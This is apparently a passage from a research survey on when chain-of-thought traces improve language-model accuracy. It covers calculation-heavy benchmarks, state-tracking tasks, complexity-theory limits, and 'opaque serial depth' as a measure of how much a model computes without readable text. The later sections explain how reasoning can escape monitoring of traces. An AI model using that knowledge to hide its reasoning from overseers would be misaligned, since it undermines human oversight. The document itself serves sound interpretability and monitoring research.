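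The test is crude. A response can put a question in the first group, but the experiment also varies the response. If a model writes equations only for problems it can solve, the first group will contain more of its successes. Sorting by the question alone would avoid this, though it would miss word problems with no symbols in them. The flaw is unlikely to overturn the result, since the subjects with the largest improvements were often mathematical too.

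The equals-sign result helps explain why two knowledge tests can give such different averages. If a share c of the questions involves calculation, the average gain is

$$G = c\,g_{\text{calc}} + (1-c)\,g_{\text{other}},$$

where the two g terms are the gains on each kind of question. Maths, physics, chemistry and engineering make up about 15% of MMLU by Wang and colleagues' count. Suppose these are the calculation questions and that they supply 95% of the 3.2-point gain. Then a trace adds about 20 points on them and only 0.2 on everything else.

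If those two gains stayed the same and only the mix of questions changed, a test with no calculation would show a gain of 0.2 points, and one that was half calculation would show about 10, close to the measured average for MMLU-Pro. This is only an illustration, because the real mix of MMLU-Pro is surely different, its calculations are harder, and 95% is the highest figure that Sprague and colleagues give. But it shows how a "knowledge" test can have an average gain of 10 points with almost no gain on the questions that test knowledge.

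### Planning a calculation and carrying it out

A trace could help a model decide what to calculate, or help it do the calculation. Sprague and colleagues separated these two effects by having models first write a formal plan, which was a short Python program for maths problems and a set of logical statements for logic problems.

In one question, Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says this is 20% too high. The plan is to find the number that gives 48 when multiplied by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. Each model could state the answer directly from its plan, work through the plan in writing, or pass the plan to a solver, which was a Python interpreter for maths and a theorem prover for logic.

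On many of the tests, writing a plan and then answering at once brought less than half of the gain. Accuracy rose much more when the model also worked through the plan in writing, and in most cases it rose further with the solver. Sprague and colleagues conclude that a trace mainly helps a model carry out steps and keep track of the results, and that it is a poor substitute for software built to do this. However, a trace works on problems that nobody has translated into code.

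This fits the small gains on factual questions, since recalling that fluorine attracts electrons most strongly involves no intermediate results to track. A plan might still help the model eliminate wrong options, but that seems to have raised MMLU scores very little.

### Tasks where a trace lowers accuracy

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, went looking for tasks where written reasoning does harm. Their idea was to borrow from psychology, where experiments have found that people sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. They adapted six such experiments for language models, and the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. These are the results for GPT-4o:

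| Task | Measure | Direct | With a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | Accuracy | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognising a face | Accuracy | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Labelling vehicles, with exceptions | Passes needed (fewer is better) | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Accuracy | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | Accuracy | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best apartment | Accuracy | 80% | 87% |

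In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. Half of the new strings did, so guessing scores 50%. Most models did worse with a trace, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear change. In the face task, the model had to find the same person among five people who matched the same verbal description. All six models tested were less accurate with a trace, perhaps because a written description leaves out the details that distinguish one face from another.

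The vehicle task shows most clearly how a trace can mislead. A model labelled ten vehicles repeatedly, with feedback, until it got them all right or had made 15 passes. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got all ten right by its second or third pass. When it wrote a trace, it kept relying on the feature and still got only eight right after 15 passes. When Liu and colleagues told it firmly to match the plates, it did as well with a trace as without. The trace therefore affected the answers, even though the model would have done better without it.

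The other three tasks didn't reproduce the human pattern. People untrained in logic get worse at spotting an inconsistency after trying to explain it away. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B improved greatly at this, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost a few points. In the apartment task, models can reread every fact about an apartment, while people have to rely on their limited memory. No model's results changed significantly on the tilted-cups task.

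The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points on the grammar task, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of 440 problems, and GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for comparison because they couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning. But, as with the two versions of Qwen3-235B, differences in training may explain part of the gap. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), which compares thinking on and off on Korean professional exams, leaves out similar pairs of OpenAI models because it is not public whether they share an architecture.

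For GPT-4o alone, the loss was 23.1 points on the full set of 4,400 problems. On what appears to be the same sample of 440, a step-by-step prompt lowered its accuracy by about 31 points, to 62.5%. The harm is therefore large, but the 36.3-point figure does not measure a change in any one model's accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether their method finds cases where thinking hurts performance better than chance does. They drew random sets of 50 results from the 378 comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had run. In 100,000 draws, no set had an average loss as large as the average across their own 50 results. This supports using psychology to look for failures, but it can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks where thinking was likely to hurt.

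### Models trained to reason

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that reasoned because a prompt told them to. Reasoning models have had much more training in what to write in a trace, and they can use it to recall related facts, compare options and correct mistakes. A task on which reasoning helped GPT-4o only slightly in 2024 might therefore show a much larger gain with a model from 2026.

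This is difficult to test on GPQA or MMLU-Pro because a model with thinking off may still reason in its visible response, as Lei and colleagues found. Some models also have no off setting. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't offer that setting.

The existing comparisons partly support the older pattern. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B did substantially worse with thinking off, especially on hard maths tests such as AIME. With thinking still off, halving the output of certain attention heads (the parts of the network that pass information between tokens) raised its accuracy on GPQA. The model's ordinary score without thinking was therefore lower than it could have been, which would make the trace look more necessary than it was. On MMLU,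 the two models described earlier from *A, B, C, or Stable?* gained only 2.3 and 1.0 points.

Even trained reasoning can hurt performance. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks involving individual characters in a text. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off, and Gemma4-31B did equally well either way on four tasks where it was already near the maximum. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, thinking helped a model see past the literal meaning of a remark, but it led the model to abandon a correct first answer on some trick questions about physics or the scope of a word.

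*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) studied questions about what other people believe and found that longer deliberation went with more failures. This may be partly because harder questions lead to longer traces, but capping the length of the thinking helped, which suggests that some of the extra thinking was itself causing failures. Models also tended to start from the options and look for a reason to pick one, and they did better when they had to reason first and then match the result to an option. On a multiple-choice test, a trace that looks like checking may therefore be a justification of an option the model already favoured.

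### Thinking in order to remember

The strongest challenge to the older conclusion comes from questions that ask only for a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested questions such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. GPT-5 gained 12 points on questions in this form and 19 on reversed ones, such as which band played its first show at a given venue. The leading models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only with thinking.

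These gains are several times larger than the average gain on MMLU, and the tasks involve hardly any calculation. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using questions that need a single fact and no chain of inferences. With reasoning, models gave correct answers that they practically never gave without it.

Other results are more modest. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 models with thinking on and with thinking off or set to its minimum. It used SimpleQA's short factual questions and FRAMES, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. Thinking raised accuracy for most models, especially on FRAMES. But at its minimum setting, GPT-5 declined to answer 75% of the FRAMES questions, so it couldn't have scored above 25%. Some of its gain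 may come from declining less often, since it might have known the facts even when it declined.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of telling models that already reason to think step by step. Recall rose by only 1.1 points on one set of trivia questions and 1.3 on another set of factual questions for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The same instruction did not help on maths, where three models got slightly worse. This suggests training on maths and code teaches models to use written reasoning to calculate, but doesn't fully teach them to use it to recall facts. Further training with rewards for correct factual answers did improve recall, so the gains on factual questions may grow with this kind of training.

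The recall results can be reconciled with MMLU's small gains. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it, while a question about Oasis requires it to produce the venue's name. MMLU also covers a lot of textbook material that models have seen many times, and thinking helps least with popular facts. No experiment seems to have varied the format, the rarity of the fact and the model's training separately, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

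For someone reading traces, the cause of these gains matters as much as their size. *Thinking to Recall* identifies two causes. First, a model writes down related facts, which make the right answer easier to retrieve. A reader can follow this and check the facts, which is worth doing because false ones make a false answer more likely. Second, the extra tokens give the model room for internal computation unrelated to their meaning. The model may then need a trace to remember a fact, even though the text reveals very little about how the model remembered it.

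## State-tracking tasks and the theory of why they need written steps

State tracking means following how something changes through a sequence of updates and reporting its final condition. On some state-tracking tasks, a reasoning trace raises accuracy from chance to nearly perfect. Sprague and colleagues found that traces help most with carrying out steps and keeping track of the results, and state-tracking tasks isolate that ability because they need almost no planning or factual recall. Computer scientists also have a mathematical theory of why some of these tasks might be impossible to answer without written steps. But the theory is about very long sequences, and many models fail after two or three updates.

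### Five people and four swaps

Suppose Ana holds an apple, Ben a book, Cal a cup, Dee a drum and Eve an egg. They then swap objects four times. Written out step by step, this is what happens:

| Update | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | book | cup | drum | egg |
| Ana and Ben swap | book | apple | cup | drum | egg |
| Ben and Cal swap | book | cup | apple | drum | egg |
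| Dee and Eve swap | book | cup | apple | egg | drum |
| Cal and Dee swap | book | cup | egg | apple | drum |

As in a written addition, each line depends only on the line above it and one new piece of the question, here a swap.

To answer directly that Dee has the apple, the model has to follow it from Ana to Ben to Cal to Dee within the few forward passes that produce the answer. It can't get the answer from the last swap alone, because a swap between Cal and Dee gives Dee the apple only if Cal already has it. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which each layer processes all the tokens in parallel and passes its results to the next layer. Within one forward pass, a result can build on an earlier result only in a later layer, and the number of layers stays the same however long the list of swaps is.

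Researchers like these tasks because they can raise the difficulty by increasing the number of updates, k, without changing anything else. A short program can work out the right answer. Outside knowledge hardly helps, since a model can't use what it knows about apples to work out who will end up with one. Researchers can also ask questions with no updates to check whether the model understands the format. A model that does well on those but badly at k = 5 is probably having trouble with the updates.

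### Coin flips and shuffled objects

Coin Flip is about the simplest test of this kind. Wei and colleagues gave each model worked examples in which two people each flipped a coin or left it alone. On new questions of the same length, LaMDA 137B scored 49.0% with direct answers, which is about chance, and 99.6% with a trace. The much smaller UL2 gained nothing, scoring 67.1% with a trace and 70.4% without.

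PaLM 540B could already answer the two-person questions directly, so written steps barely improved its accuracy. On questions with three or four people, its direct answers failed, while written steps still worked, though less reliably. The accuracy gain therefore became large when the sequence grew by one or two updates. Part of that increase may have occurred because the longer questions no longer matched the examples in the prompt.

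The tests that Wei and colleagues used to find out why written steps help in maths gave even clearer results here. LaMDA scored 50.7% with dots in place of the steps and 50.2% with the steps after the answer. The wording of the examples mattered more than in maths. When two other members of the team wrote the steps, accuracy was 77.5% and 71.4%, and the second figure varied widely with the order of the examples.

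One weakness of Coin Flip as a test of state tracking is that a model can solve it without tracking the coin. The worked examples count the flips and check whether the total is odd or even, without giving the coin's position after each person. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so a model could count them all at once in a single pass.

The order does matter in Tracking Shuffled Objects, a task from the BIG-bench test collection in which pairs of people swap objects. Kojima and colleagues ran the three-object version on text-davinci-002. Direct accuracy was 31.3%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing, and the instruction to think step by step raised it to 52.4%. With the other phrase for drawing out the answer, accuracy rose from 29.7% to 52.9%. The gain is 21 to 23 points with either phrase, so it doesn't depend on the choice of phrase as the false gain on StrategyQA did. Still,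 the model got nearly half of the questions wrong with a trace, which suggests that it often got a single swap wrong.

### Accuracy by number of updates

Direct answers get worse as updates are added, but a single average doesn't show how quickly. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured this by asking a question at every step from zero to ten updates. They used three small worlds. In the first, three people in a line swap places, and the model must say whether one is to the left or right of another. In the second, three people swap what they are holding (an apple, a banana or nothing). In the third, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off.

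The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024, first when the prompt did not ask for reasoning and then when it did.

| Updates | Places in a line | Objects in hands | Room lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 → 96% | 100 → 100% | 100 → 100% |
| 1 | 82 → 86% | 100 → 100% | 96 → 100% |
| 2 | 54 → 88% | 58 → 72% | 90 → 98% |
| 3 | 34 → 80% | 38 → 86% | 92 → 98% |
| 5 | 66 → 90% | 32 → 82% | 88 → 98% |
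| 8 | 62 → 76% | 24 → 82% | 82 → 98% |
| 10 | 52 → 84% | 24 → 62% | 68 → 98% |
| Guessing | about 50% | about 33% | about 50% |

The hands task shows the pattern most clearly. With one swap, the model was always right, with or without a trace. From three swaps to eight, accuracy averaged 33% without a trace, which is no better than guessing, and 84% with one. Each row covers only 50 questions, so a ten-point difference between neighbouring rows means little, but a 51-point gap across six rows is too large to be noise.

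The lights task is easier because a model doesn't have to track every change. Each switch sets a light to on or off regardless of its previous state, so the model only needs to find the last press that affects the room in question. This probably explains why Llama's direct answers were still right 68% of the time after ten presses.

Weaker models gained much less on the swaps. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, averaged 32.5% on the hands task when answering directly and 34.7% with a trace, over five to ten updates. On the lights, it went from 40.8% to 76.2%. Rezaee and colleagues conclude that older and smaller models struggle to use their own text as memory. That may be right, but the prompts could also be a cause. In the solved example for the hands task, the "reasoning" is only a statement that, considering all the previous swaps, Person B is now holding a banana. It gives no intermediate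 states, whereas the example for the lights goes through the presses one at a time. Mixtral may have copied the example's format, in which case its small gain on the swaps is weak evidence of what full written steps would have done.

Another of their results shows why swaps are hard. In a variant of the line task, people moved left or right by a whole number of places instead of swapping. This variant needs arithmetic, yet the models did better on it when they wrote a trace. The models added up all of one person's moves, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, without working through the updates in order. Swaps don't allow this because their order matters. If Ana starts with the apple and swaps with Ben before Ben swaps with Cal, Cal ends up with it, but if the swaps happen in the reverse order, Ben does.

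GPT-4o scored at least 90% on all three tasks at every number of updates, whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning. It probably wrote out its reasoning even when not asked, since its responses grew longer with more updates almost as consistently without the request (a correlation of 0.85) as with it (0.91). As with the models that Lei and colleagues tested with thinking turned off, its score without the request therefore doesn't show how well it does without a trace. Llama 3 70B showed a weaker form of this pattern, with a correlation of 0.35 without the request, so its true gains from reasoning may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

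All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison, by number of swaps, for the frontier models of 2026. The closest tests have newer models follow a chain through lookup tables without writing anything down.

### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, tested only direct answers. Their study shows how well models do without a trace when there is more to track, but it can't show how much a trace would improve accuracy. Their task has seven boxes, each holding up to three objects. Twelve operations put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes, and the model must then list exactly what a box contains. The objects, such as a book, a rock and a brain, have no usual place that a model could guess.

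They designed it after finding a serious flaw in earlier work. Other researchers had trained a small classifier to predict the contents of beakers from a model's internal activity, and it was right about 75% of the time. But 62.7% of the beakers ended in the same state they started in, and another 24.9% started filled and ended empty, which can be predicted from an instruction to drain them. On the remaining 12.4%, which required tracking, the classifier was right 3.1% of the time.

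So difficulty depends on how many updates affect the thing being asked about, not how many the text contains. Rezaee and colleagues ran into the same problem when they put five people in the line instead of three. The task did not get harder, probably because more of the questions were about people whose relative positions had not changed.

Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy by the number of operations on the box itself. GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. Only text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, consistently beat a strong guessing baseline. After seven operations on a box, it still listed the contents correctly more than 25% of the time. In a follow-up, OpenAI models trained on large amounts of code did better than those trained mainly on ordinary text.

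Even these answers were not completely direct. The prompt asked text-davinci-003 for the contents of all seven boxes, and the model did worse when asked about one box at a time. Listing the other boxes may have worked as a short reasoning trace, because it recorded where the model had already put an object.

In a harder version, some operations moved "the contents of Box 1" into another box without naming the objects, so the model had to know what was in Box 1 at that point. Accuracy fell rapidly towards the baseline as these sequences of operations grew longer. When the text names every moved object, a model can search for mentions of it, but this version omits some of those mentions.

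A transformer that fails the task may still be able to learn to do it in its layers. When Kim and Schuster trained T5, a small text model, on the boxes, it became nearly perfect. After training on sequences of at most two operations, it still got more than 45% right on longer ones. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) linked success on the boxes to training on code in several other model families. The format also has a large effect. In the same paper, small models often lost points by ignoring the answer format or leaving out objects. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes the earlier conclusion that a model needs at least 7 billion parameters and vast amounts of code. When the changes happened in a natural story instead of among numbered boxes, models with under a billion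 parameters did far better than earlier studies had suggested, while people were far from perfect. A model that scores low on an artificial task when answering directly may therefore be able to follow more in ordinary text, and need a trace less, than its score suggests.

### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

The experiments show that models often fail to track updates without writing them down. Theorists ask whether any transformer could succeed without written steps, however it is trained. They answer using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

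The argument uses two classes of problem, TC0 and NC1. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. These circuits may get wider as the input gets longer, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. Their gates can take any number of inputs and check whether at least a set number of them are on. NC1 circuits use simpler gates with two inputs each, but their number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not, but nobody has proved it.

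The argument then runs as follows.

1. A transformer that answers at once has a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that such a network can solve only problems in TC0, provided that it stores its numbers with limited precision.
2. Working out the combined effect of any list of rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1. If a TC0 circuit could do it for lists of every length, TC0 circuits could solve everything in NC1.
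3. The two classes would then be the same.
4. So if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can directly answer the swap question for lists of every length.

Written steps remove the limit. On each line, the model reads the latest arrangement and the next swap, then writes the new arrangement. Each line takes a fixed amount of computation, and a list of k swaps gets k lines. Rezaee and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Zhiyuan Li and others that a transformer allowed to write as many intermediate tokens as it needs can use the text as memory and solve problems of this serial kind. The dots in the coin-flip experiment provide extra passes but no such memory, because they are the same whatever the model has computed so far.

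The theorem applies only when there are at least five objects. With four or fewer, a fixed number of layers is enough in principle for lists of any length, and the same is true of coin flips. The swap tests by Kojima and colleagues and the main ones by Rezaee and colleagues used three objects, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It also can't explain why Llama 3 70B, which has dozens of layers, was guessing after three swaps. Those failures come from what the model learned rather than from a limit of its architecture.

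### Sixteen swaps, one at a time or in pairs

Even with five objects, a transformer doesn't need a layer for every swap. We can see why by repeating the four swaps from the first example three more times, which makes k = 16. We repeat them only to keep the example short, and the method works for any list.

One swap at a time takes 16 rounds, each of which needs the result of the one before. These are the arrangements after every fourth swap:

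| Swaps done | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | apple | book | cup | drum | egg |
| 4 | book | cup | egg | apple | drum |
| 8 | cup | egg | drum | book | apple |
| 12 | egg | drum | apple | cup | book |
| 16 | drum | apple | book | egg | cup |

The other way is to combine the swaps before applying them to any objects. If Ana and Ben swap and then Ben and Cal swap, the net effect is that Ana gets what Ben had, Ben gets what Cal had, and Cal gets what Ana had. This rule holds whatever they are carrying, so the model can work it out without knowing the results of earlier swaps. It can therefore combine all eight pairs of neighbouring swaps at the same time.

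That leaves eight rules. The second round joins them in pairs to make four, the third makes two, and the fourth makes one. From the second round on, all the rules in a round are identical here because the swaps repeat. Each entry shows whose object a person receives:

| Round | Swaps covered by each rule | Rules left | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Ben's | Cal's | Eve's | Ana's | Dee's |
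| 3 | 8 | 2 | Cal's | Eve's | Dee's | Ben's | Ana's |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | Dee's | Ana's | Ben's | Eve's | Cal's |

By the last row, Ana has Dee's drum and Ben has Ana's apple, exactly as in the first table. The total work is about the same, since there are 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 combinations in place of 16 updates. What shrinks is the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other, from 16 to 4. In general, the number of rounds is

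$$\lceil \log_2 k \rceil,$$

the base-2 logarithm of k, rounded up. A list of 1,024 swaps needs 10 rounds and a list of a million needs 20. If each round took four layers, a network with 80 layers could in principle combine about a million swaps in one pass.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the logarithm of k keeps growing and any fixed number of layers is eventually too few. But it greatly weakens the practical conclusion. The theorem rules out a single network that works for every k, while someone who reads traces usually cares about a particular k, such as 10 or 100.

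The example of five people and their objects, which has 120 possible arrangements, is one of many finite-state automata, systems with a limited number of possible states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that shortcuts through far fewer layers than updates are "ubiquitous" for such systems, and that some systems need only a fixed number of layers for sequences of any length. In its experiments, models also learned shortcuts through ordinary training.

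Some task designs still make the chain hard to shorten. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) extended the boxes task to 32 operations, did not name the objects being moved, and put objects in only half of the boxes so that each object moved more often. The paper argues that this is harder for standard transformers because more operations depend on earlier ones.

### Whether trained models use either method

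The theorems concern what some setting of a network's weights could compute. They don't show that training will find that setting, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside models trained specifically to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One closely resembles an associative scan, which combines the swaps in pairs. The other first determines whether an even or an odd number of swaps would produce the final order. This rules out half of the possible orders, or 60 of the 120 for five objects, and a scan then helps to choose among the rest. So a language model can learn the efficient shortcut, at least when training concentrates on this one task.

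Models without that special training seem to use a cruder method. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied direct answers to the boxes task, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023 that Meta trained on code. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given fact from a model's internal activity. Just before the model answered, a probe for which box each mentioned object was in scored below 30% (chance was about 12%). A probe for whether an object was in the box the question asked about scored nearly 90% (chance was about 50%).

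This suggests that CodeLlama waits until the question names a box and then gathers the relevant mentions from the whole text at once, rather than keeping track of every box as it reads. Tang and colleagues also checked whether it then worked through that box's earlier contents one layer at a time, which would have meant carrying out the step-by-step method internally. They found no sign of this in CodeLlama or in Llama 3.1 70B.

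Gathering mentions works until an operation cancels an earlier one. When an object is removed from a box, the model gives the object a tag, which suppresses it as an answer for every box, not only the one it came out of. This should cause errors when someone takes an object out and later puts it back. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict new kinds of mistakes, confirmed that the models made them, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

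They suspect that models have little need to track states in order when every operation names its objects. That would fit the drop that Kim and Schuster saw when some operations no longer named them. It might also help explain why direct accuracy falls so early on other tasks, even though pairwise combination would need only two or three rounds. However, the probes covered only the boxes.

The theorems also don't show whether a model used the steps it wrote. A model that can combine 16 swaps internally could still write all 16 arrangements when asked, and the lines would be correct even if the answer didn't depend on them. If the list is too long for its layers, the model must pass intermediate results through the text, so the trace as a whole becomes necessary. Even then, the theorems allow the tokens to carry those results in a form a person wouldn't recognise. The list length at which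 a particular model starts to need the text depends on its opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of dependent computation it can do without passing through readable text, and on how well training has taught it to use that depth.

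## How much a model can work out without writing it down

Whether a task needs a reasoning trace depends on how well the model does without one. Models keep getting better at answering directly, so a task that needed a trace in 2024 may not need one now. A model's architecture limits how much it can compute in sequence without writing anything readable. Tests of direct answers show that models do far less in practice than this limit allows, but the amount is growing.

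### The longest unreadable path

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory, to measure how much a model can compute in sequence. It doesn't count layers because engineers disagree on what a layer is, and an attention layer does more in sequence than a plain multiplication.

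They break the network down into small operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the depth of the network is that of the shallowest one:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C} \text{length}(P).$$

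Here C ranges over circuits that compute f, and P over the paths through each one. The size of C can be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, a table listing the output for every possible input would count as a circuit and could make a deep network look shallow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Additions take the most care because a gate adds only two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore takes two rounds, using the same pairing that reduced sixteen swaps to four rounds.

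| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | Apply function | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Whole network** | | | | **9** |

A language model runs its network again for every token, so the path of computation from question to answer gets longer with each token of the trace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in the computation as readable, in this case the tokens, and measure opaque serial depth as the longest stretch between them. For an ordinary transformer, that stretch is a single forward pass, even if the model writes thousands of tokens.

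Upper bounds were calculated by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the bound for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Model size has a larger effect, but the largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest and only 2.6 times the depth.

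Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds. It overestimates the Gemma figures by about 28% because it misses some shortcuts that a person would find. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. This test model had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this model, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

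They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower opaque depth than dense ones, where every parameter is active. The comparison is loose. They ran the test model at 512 tokens and Gemma at its full length, though by the hand formula this would change Gemma's bound by only 128 steps. A bigger problem is that the test model has just 28 layers and a different design, so the experts may not be the main reason for its low depth.

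### Architectures that think between tokens

Standard transformers have a low opaque depth because their computation has to pass through a readable token before it can go through the layers again. Other architectures remove that requirement. The table shows how opaque depth grows, ignoring constant factors, where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of values the model holds for each token.

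| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Transformer that runs its layers k times per token | k times one forward pass |
| Recurrent network that passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Model that feeds its hidden state back in for R steps in place of a written trace | R × L (log T + log D) |
| Model with a long-term memory of unreadable activations | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

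The figure for the looped transformer in the second row comes from Redwood Research, and the other results come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Redwood has turned opaque serial depth into a more specific standard that it wants AI companies to report, called NLS depth ("natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth).

Its main addition is a precise and fairly permissive rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce human media, such as text or code, at that point in the computation. Its developers must not have added outputs without human meaning or repurposed familiar tokens to carry another kind of data. Under this rule, a thousand steps of reasoning in hidden states have a thousand times the depth of one pass. A trace that ordinary training has turned into gibberish still counts as readable. Redwood Research accepts this flaw because the rule lets a company work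 out the depth before training the model.

The measure depends on what a network computes, not on how the software runs it. Mamba usually passes a hidden state from one token to the next, but an equivalent calculation can do the same work in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. Text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage at once over many rounds, can also have low depth if only text passes between the rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that such a model might still lose something valuable, because its intermediate drafts may not lay out an argument as a chain of thought often does.

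### Why a depth of thousands is not thousands of thoughts

Redwood Research also calculated a bound for Gemma 3 1B and got 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. Both are valid upper bounds. Redwood's is lower because each of its gates can do more, applying any function to two 32-bit values, and because its calculation uses more shortcuts. Depths are therefore comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

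The breakdown of the lower figure shows what the steps consist of. The model has 22 layers in which each token attends to the last 512 tokens, with a depth of 73 each, and 4 layers that cover the whole text, with a depth of 79 each. Choosing the output token adds 32:

$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954.$$

Most of the 73 steps in an ordinary layer add up long lists of products. One of these sums has 1,152 terms and takes 10 rounds. Tracking one swap of objects presumably takes many of these steps, perhaps several layers' worth. Training also has to find weights that make use of the layers, and Llama 3 70B's failures on short lists of swaps show that it doesn't always find them.

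Some steps add to a model's measured depth without contributing to its reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 steps across its 61 layers. The procedure has no learned parameters, so it can't carry out a hidden plan. Redwood Research calls the resulting high depth score a flaw in its own definition of depth.

A bound on depth is useful for identifying tasks that a model can't do without writing something readable, which are those that need more steps in sequence than the bound allows. The model may still fail at a task that needs fewer steps, so researchers have to test the model to find out whether it can do it.

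### Measuring direct answers in human time

The 3-minute estimate for GPT-5.5 comes from the largest set of such tests. Redwood Research and its collaborators, extending earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, tested 14 models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026) on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, knowledge, the use of software tools and questions related to safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

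To calculate a model's time horizon, the researchers needed to know how long each question takes a person with a calculator, paper and pencil. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it for estimates. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

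The 3-minute figure is very uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 post about a newer model, gives the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 as 0.84 to 62 minutes. The horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with an interval of 167 to 691 days.

The researchers also measured difficulty without using human times. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can answer half of the questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. That horizon has doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days. The two growth rates agree, which makes it less likely that errors in the human times created the trend.

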